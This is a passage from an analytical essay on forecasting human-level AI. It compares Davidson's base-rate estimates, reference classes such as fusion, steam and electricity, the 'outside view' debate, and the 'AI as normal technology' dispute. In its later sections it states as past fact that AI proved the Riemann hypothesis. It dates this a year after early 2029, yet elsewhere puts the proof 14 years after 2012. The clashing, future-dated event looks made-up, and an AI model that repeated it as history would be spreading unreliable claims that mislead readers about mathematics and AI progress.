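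Counting effort in absolute amounts instead of percentages has a much larger effect. Suppose each year of one researcher's work has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. At 11 percent annual growth, the total work done by 2046 will be eight times the total done by 2026, so seven-eighths of it will come after 2026. Laplace's rule then gives an 88 percent chance of success by 2046.

Under this assumption, the median date is always one doubling of total effort away, or between six and seven years. Human-level AI would be "always seven years away", with a slip of 1. A commenter in the forum discussion reaches a similar result by assuming that the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, in which case the median person in that group lives only one doubling before it arrives.

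Davidson rejects the absolute count because a forecaster using it would be just as hopeful about the next year even after a thousand years of growing effort and continuous failure. He prefers to count percentage increases in effort because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take. This choice is reasonable, but the historical record doesn't determine it. The same seventy years and the same growth rate can give 22 or 88 percent, depending on whether a researcher's work counts for as much today as it did in 1960.

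### Davidson's results

Davidson's report gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming it had not arrived by the end of 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last row is not a pure base rate, because some of the calculations behind it borrow Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution. Half the weight in its central and high estimates goes to calculations that start counting only once a training run had used as much computation as a brain uses in two weeks, so they include very few failures.

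Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent, left 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any rule that had predicted AGI by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100. Cotra's report gave almost 80 percent by 2100. The two estimates for 2100 differ so much mainly because Cotra estimated how much computing power would be enough for AGI, while Davidson assumed a forecaster who has no idea how far away AGI is.

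The 8 percent is now out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent, because fewer years would remain. But his central case assumed that the most expensive training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, a level that Cotra expected by 2025. Correcting that assumption would raise the figure.

### An atom or a journey

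The most common objection to these calculations is that research is not a series of independent trials. A commenter on Davidson's post about Laplace's rule points out that better technology should make success more likely over time. Another, responding to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, argues that there is no clear "first trial" and calls the approach useless.

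Davidson tested part of this objection by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. In this model, the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for several decades and then slowly falls. After about fifty years, it is within a factor of two of the yearly chance in the simpler model, provided both models give the same chance of success in the first century. So the independence assumption distorts the estimate less than it seems to, at least for someone who cannot tell how many steps are left.

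Knowing what work remains can greatly change the estimate. Suppose AGI needs three unrelated abilities and researchers have failed at each of them since 1956. Laplace's rule gives each ability a 20 percent chance of being achieved between 2020 and 2036, so the chance of achieving all three is 0.8 percent. If only one step remained and researchers were visibly close to completing it, the chance could be far higher than any in Davidson's table. His isolated forecaster could not tell these situations apart, but someone who can use today's AI systems has at least some evidence about which is closer to the truth.

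Davidson accepts that his method is of little use when people can measure progress toward an event, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or when the event has obvious early signs, as a large colony on Mars would. A radioactive atom shows neither progress nor early signs before it decays. It looks the same a second beforehand as it did twenty years earlier, so no measurement of it would improve the forecast.

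To test whether AI is more like an atom, whose expected wait to decay never shrinks, or a journey, whose remaining time does, we can choose a measure and a finishing line in advance and check whether the predicted wait shrinks on schedule. For example, the finishing line could be tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is a little over six doublings from METR's 27-hour time horizon, or just under two years at 3.6 months per doubling. If the predicted wait has fallen to about one year by the end of 2027, the slip is 0, and the task measure is behaving like a journey.

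That alone would not show that human-level AI was approaching, because year-long software tasks may be the wrong milestone. AI would also have to become able to do most other mental work at about the time it could complete them. If it didn't, a forecaster using that milestone would have measured progress toward something else. Switching to three-year tasks would then let the predicted date slip again, which the measurement was supposed to prevent.

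## Which technologies AI should be compared with

Base rates for AI differ mainly because forecasters count different past cases. Davidson tried four reference classes and had to combine them by judgement. Others compare AI with fusion, solar panels, electricity or unproved theorems and arrive at very different dates. Such comparisons work well for curriculum projects and railways because people have finished many similar ones, but nobody has a comparable list of finished projects for AI.

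### Where reference classes work

Daniel Kahneman often described a team he led in Israel in the 1970s, which was writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked the members how much longer they needed to finish a draft, and their answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly worse than average. The members carried on and finished eight years later, but the schools never used the course.

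Fox's own guess a few minutes earlier had been about two years. He knew how the other teams had done, but he did not use that knowledge until someone asked him about it.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied the same idea to written records. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported on 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects, nine in ten of which had cost more than planned. Rail projects overran by 45 percent on average and roads by 20 percent. The British transport department later turned such figures into a rule that planners of a new railway should add 40 percent to their estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 percent if they will accept only a one-in-five chance of overspending. Planners can follow this rule without knowing what will go wrong.

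The choice of class matters even with this much data. In Flyvbjerg's later collection of more than 16,000 projects, solar power projects went over budget by about 1 percent on average and nuclear power projects by about 120 percent. A class of "power stations" that included both would mislead planners of either kind. But a planner knows which kind is being built and can look at many finished examples of it.

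A forecaster of human-level AI can't narrow the class in this way, because there is no finished case. They have to use a broader class, such as "ambitious technologies", whose members have little in common with AI or with each other. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a list of conditions under which experts usually judge well, such as repetitive tasks and problems they can break into parts. AI forecasting clearly met only one of the conditions, that people expect some errors.

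### One question, four classes

Suppose four forecasters each use a different reference class to predict whether human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, by the end of 2046.

AI can be compared with long-promised technologies such as fusion. In straight lines fitted to fusion forecasts, the predicted date slipped by 0.57 to 0.75 years for every year that passed, so each year of waiting brought fusion only three to five months closer. At that pace, a technology arrives within twenty years only if people now say it is at most five to nine years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by around 2057, which would become a date between 2098 and 2150. But a company head's forecast of three years would become seven to twelve. So treating AI exactly like fusion rules out AGI in the next twenty years only if the forecaster also decides that the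 company heads are wrong.

The class of long-promised technologies also tends to leave out successes. People usually list things that still don't exist, such as fusion power plants and cities in space. Electric rockets and computer chess champions were long promised too, but people stopped thinking of them that way once they existed. If technologies leave the class when they arrive, its success rate will always be zero.

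The second forecaster compares AI with technologies that have made fast, measurable progress. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that better algorithms and more computing power together improve AI 12- to 15-fold a year, while solar installations grew about 1.5-fold a year. Even if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year only until 2030 and 2.5-fold a year after that, its total growth by 2046 would be tens of thousands of times the trillionfold increase that Alexander used to explain Cotra's forecast. To this forecaster, human-level AI by 2046 looks very likely.

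However, solar panels are a finished product, while effective compute is an input to human-level AI, and nobody knows how much of it is needed. Fast trends can also stop. Passenger planes became about five times faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, but apart from Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, they have not become faster since.

The third forecaster uses what economists call general-purpose technologies, inventions that change many industries, such as steam and electricity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to raise productivity noticeably. Waits of forty and sixty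 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2062 and 2082. But steam engines and dynamos already worked when those waits began, so the forecaster can use this class to predict when a machine will have effects, not when it will be invented.

The fourth forecaster treats human-level AI as an unsolved scientific problem. The Poincaré conjecture took 99 years to prove, the four-colour theorem 124, and Fermat's last theorem more than 350. Davidson's rate for mathematical conjectures is about 1 in 170 a year, which gives an 11 percent chance of a solution within twenty years. Famous conjectures are a biased sample, though, because problems that are solved quickly rarely become famous.

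| Reference class | Human-level AI by 2046? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long-promised technologies | No, if experts' dates slip as fusion's did; yes, if company heads' dates do | Technologies leave the class when they arrive |
| Fast measured progress | Very likely | Nobody knows how far the trend has to go |
| General-purpose technologies | No answer; large economic effects after about 2060 | The count starts when the machine already works |
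| Unsolved scientific problems | About 11 percent | Easy problems never become famous |

Averaging these answers would be a mistake, because counting past technologies can't show whether human-level AI needs only more of the work companies are already doing or an idea that nobody has had.

### Choosing a class to fit the conclusion

With so many reference classes available, people can pick one that supports what they already believe. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates this with two base rates for AI killing everyone. One person counts roughly a hundred big inventions since people began farming, finds that humanity survived them all, and puts the base rate at zero. Another says that about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent one, which wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate is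 100 percent. Readers of the forum LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis".

Alexander's second reference class is rather strained, since no earlier species built its successor and some may have evolved into theirs. But this weakness helps his point, because a critic who rejects the class has to argue about what AI is like, and using a base rate was supposed to avoid that argument.

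A forecaster can still find a better comparison than tennis. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in some way the forecaster's model ignores, and asking whether the model would still hold. They tried this on the economist Robin Hanson's argument, based on the timing of earlier economic revolutions, that another is due. If the Industrial Revolution depended on a historical accident, its date could easily have been different, and the pattern in the dates means little. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, did much better on the test because it seemed to need only a market economy and no major catastrophes.

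Fusion does badly on this test because its delays partly reflect US energy budgets. If Congress had funded the generous version of the 1976 plan, fusion's dates might have slipped much less, or at least differently. Using fusion's delays to estimate AI's would carry over the effects of those budget decisions.

Some people reject all four classes. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, 2025) group language models with pictures and writing, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated. They consider it a basic mistake to see these models as intelligent agents. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask when AI will match a person. Their view fits a chatbot that summarises an encyclopedia better than a system that proves a new theorem, because the new proof was not part of the information people had accumulated.

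### What people call the "outside view"

Arguments about reference classes are harder to settle when people use the term "outside view" for methods that involve no reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed methods he had heard people call outside views, including extending a trend, averaging several models, trusting a survey, correcting for bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Cotra's model appeared on both this list and his list of "inside views".

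Kokotajlo complains that these other methods get undeserved credit from the success of reference classes. Suppose someone says that optimists are more likely to work on AI, and adds ten years to every forecast "on the outside view". This forecaster picked ten years by intuition and may have overlooked a bias in the other direction, whereas a railway planner who adds 57 percent can point to the projects that the number came from. Kokotajlo wants people to drop the term "outside view" and name the method they used.

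A reader who reviewed Kokotajlo's post objected that people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to give those up. Another reader still found the distinction useful, because "outside" methods are based on patterns and "inside" ones on how things work. That seems right, but it doesn't answer most of Kokotajlo's complaint. Someone who knows that a forecast comes from a pattern still doesn't know how many cases are in the pattern or how closely they resemble AI.

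### A perfect record of failure

A record of failed forecasts doesn't by itself show whether a technology is late or will never arrive, because early forecasts fail in both cases. In 1996, the year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a sceptic could have said correctly that forecasts of a computer world chess champion had been failing for almost thirty years.

In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor will keep giving warnings that turn out to be wrong. The patient will have less and less reason to listen, and may stop listening just before the dose becomes dangerous.

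The record still has some value. Seventy years without human-level AI lower the chance of getting it next year, though only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 on Davidson's preferred assumptions. Failures also count heavily against a forecaster who was certain each time. If a patient survives five doses of a drug, a doctor who said each dose would be fatal has been wrong five times, but a doctor who gave each dose a 5 percent chance of killing the patient would have expected this result.

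### Rules that are almost always right

The opposite error is to trust a rule because it has almost always been right. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a futurist who dismisses every prediction of upheaval, including that flying cars will arrive, that cryptocurrency will replace dollars, and that the latest invention will change everything. This futurist has the best record in the field, but could be replaced by a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting".

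Another of his stories shows the harm in relying on the rock. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, with faint warning signs. Some of the queen's advisers study the signs and sometimes raise false alarms. Others secretly consult a rock marked "The volcano is not erupting." The second group is right nearly every year and gets the promotions, until nobody at court is studying the volcano. On these figures, the rock is right 99.9 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one eruption in five hundred years is 39 percent.

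Alexander's main worry is false confidence. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that a volcano won't erupt may become 99.999 percent sure after hearing several experts agree. That increase is justified if the experts' evidence makes an eruption a hundred times less likely. If they only repeated the rule, the listener has learned nothing and should stay at 99.9 percent. The same applies to a panel of AI experts who all say "not soon". Their agreement is useful evidence if they separately examined what current systems can't do, but it adds very little if they all relied on the observation that such forecasts usually fail.

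A rule that is almost always right is still a good rule for most purposes, and a person who ignores it will fall for many scams. Alexander recommends only that somebody keep watching the volcano, not that anyone bet on an eruption every year. For AI timelines, the rule "not this year" has been right every year since 1956, and applying it required no knowledge of computers.

### Uncertainty in both directions

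In his 2023 post, Alexander describes another mistake, the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue that because nobody can predict a situation at all, it will be fine. He criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press and nobody can foresee those of AI, so society should go ahead with AI. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, their complete uncertainty about its purpose would not be reassuring.

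According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, many critics of Cotra's forecast mistakenly took its uncertainty as a sign that AI was far off. Greater uncertainty can raise the chance that AI arrives early. For example, a forecaster who spreads the chance of arrival evenly from 2040 to 2060 gives no chance of it by 2036. If the forecaster spreads it evenly from 2030 to 2070 instead, the middle date is still 2050, but the chance by 2036 rises to 15 percent.

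Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. This can't work for dates, because a person who knows nothing about AI would have to give it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and the same chance of arriving by 2046, which leaves no chance of it arriving in the ten years between. Being uncertain is a reason to give a wider range of dates, but it isn't a reason to put the middle of that range at any particular date.

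### Comparing AI with electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed recent case for comparing AI with a particular class of technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare it with electricity, computers and the internet, and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their slow spread through society. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. People had to find out what worked by trial and error, and better motors would not have removed that need.

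Narayanan and Kapoor find the same delays in AI. They examined about fifty uses of statistical prediction to guide decisions about people, such as predicting who is likely to commit a crime, and found that most relied on methods that were decades old. When hospitals did adopt a complicated program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made it look accurate in tests on old records but didn't help doctors who had not yet recognised the illness.

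They also argue that counts of users exaggerate how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those came out. (Todd's figure of 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025 suggests that use has since grown, though tasks and hours are not the same measure.)

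AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis program, but in one study 76 percent of doctors had already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. So the two sides disagree even about what doctors are doing now. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot changed a treatment, which is what matters.

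The AI Futures Project's better argument is that the first companies that need to adopt AI are the ones building it, and they can use their own models for research without rebuilding factories or waiting for a regulator. If this speeds up their research enough, later systems could help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. Anthropic's use of Claude for over 90 percent of its code contributions fits the claim that AI companies can adopt AI quickly, whereas factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But it isn't evidence that later systems could help remove the obstacles elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think a better design can't remove most of these obstacles, because they lie outside the AI system, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world experience.

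"AI as Normal Technology" uses driverless cars to show how slowly a system gains experience when mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so there can be no fixed law that learning must take decades. This is a good objection to a permanent limit on learning speed, but it doesn't show how soon a machine could learn as quickly, because a teenager starts with sixteen years' experience of objects, people and roads.

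### Does AI have to be used widely before it can improve?

The comparison with electricity affects forecasts of human-level AI only if AI has to be widely used before it can reach that level. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because they expect that a system as capable as people will have to learn from use in the real world, one industry at a time. Slow adoption would then also slow the technology's development. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that skills learned in one field carry over to others instead. A system that became superhuman at programming might learn to plan and correct itself well enough to pick up other work with little feedback.

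*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related objection that gradual early effects do not prove that AI belongs with earlier technologies. The early years would look much the same whether or not it does. Four years after Edison opened his power station, electricity had not raised productivity either. Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI could be at the start of a forty-year wait for productivity gains or close to a sudden change.

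Both camps agree that whether AI counts as a normal technology depends on how soon "strong AGI" arrives. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. All five agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the comparison with electricity will have failed. Using that comparison to prove that strong AGI is decades away would therefore be circular, because the comparison holds only if strong AGI is not close.

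The five also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Only a year later, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. One could defend the forecast by saying that mathematics is not a science or that people were involved, but the proof is still a problem for the idea that AI has to spread through an industry before it can do that industry's hardest work. Mathematics may be a special case, because people can check a proof without running experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for medicine or economic policy, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people.

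### Routine work and insight

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which takes hard work and money, and "insight", which takes a new idea. They thought people were fairly good at predicting grind. Video games take a lot of creative work, for example, but their announced release dates are seldom ridiculously wrong. Moore's law was their best example, since the efforts of many engineers averaged out to steady growth. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. They saw no good way to estimate when someone would prove it, and noted that mathematicians rarely make such estimates.

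Armstrong and Sotala were a little too confident that grind, or routine work, can be predicted. Nine in ten of the transport projects Flyvbjerg studied cost more than planned, and Europe's section of the ITER vessel took 16 years to build. Armstrong and Sotala do note that managers estimate best when they aren't directly involved in a project. The important difference from insight is that errors about routine work have a known size. A planner can add 57 percent to the estimated cost of a railway, but nobody could have said what percentage to add to an estimate of how long it would take to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

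They tentatively suggested that the problem was unlikely to be solved soon because it had been open for so long. It was then 153 years old, and the proof came 14 years later. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule would have given about an 8 percent chance of a proof within that time. The suggestion was therefore reasonable, and the outcome was mildly surprising. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to allow for much larger errors should lead people to expect such surprises.

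The use of AI in the proof blurs the distinction. Companies have improved AI largely through scheduled, expensive work, such as building larger data centres and training models for longer. If systems built this way can supply new ideas, enough routine work may produce insight. But that does not yet make the insight predictable. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this rank around 2054, even though companies were already building the data centres.

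Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast of human-level AI based on computing power only if the forecaster could show that no new insight was necessary, and they noted that such forecasts often left this step out. Forecasters now have better evidence that none is needed than they did in 2012, because AI has advanced a long way since 2020 without the new approach that Yudkowsky expected. But steady progress so far can't prove that nothing is missing. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove and could tell when they had succeeded, whereas if human-level AI needs another idea, nobody has written down what it is.

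More researchers may not find new ideas faster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while they followed more fashionable ideas. They cite a study of 241 academic subjects by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers now publish an enormous number. The effect could be weaker if AI systems do some of the searching, but these systems might also learn the preferences of the researchers whose papers they train on.

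### A finishing line that moves

Forecasters could agree on a class of technologies and a method and still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived. Alexander wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI", since it was the kind of AI that most people had expected to be decades away. Most forecasters still predicted that AGI would arrive later. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will necessarily recognize AGI even after someone has built it.

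Narayanan and Kapoor compare the tests of AI to a mountain with false summits. For decades researchers treated the Turing test as the goal, because they assumed that a machine that passed it could do many other things. Language models can now arguably pass it without having all of those other abilities, so researchers chose a harder test. Sceptics who propose harder tests get accused of moving the goalposts. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can design a good test for machines far more advanced than the present ones.

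Definitions that depend on the economy move for another reason. One common definition of AGI is a system that can do all economically valuable work. But when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Suppose every ten years AI learns to do half of the work people are then paid for, and people replace it with new kinds of work. AI would improve enormously over a century, but at the end of each decade it could still do only half of the work people were paid for when that decade began. Human-level AI could then remain "twenty years away" even if forecasts of what the machines would be able to do were accurate.

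Fixing the definition solves this problem, but a fixed definition can be too narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040. Anyone can check whether a machine has passed the exams, but passing them would not show that it could replace a physicist, let alone people in every other job.

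A fair compromise is to let people reject a test only if they do so before a machine passes it. The joint statement in Asterisk comes close to meeting this condition. Its five signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on nearly all the standard tests of the time. They also said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably handle the request "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to London by mistake. If AI has perfect test scores in 2029 and still sometimes makes that mistake, the sceptics among them can deny that it is human-level without changing their standard after the fact. If it books the flight correctly every time, they will need a different reason, which they have not yet given.
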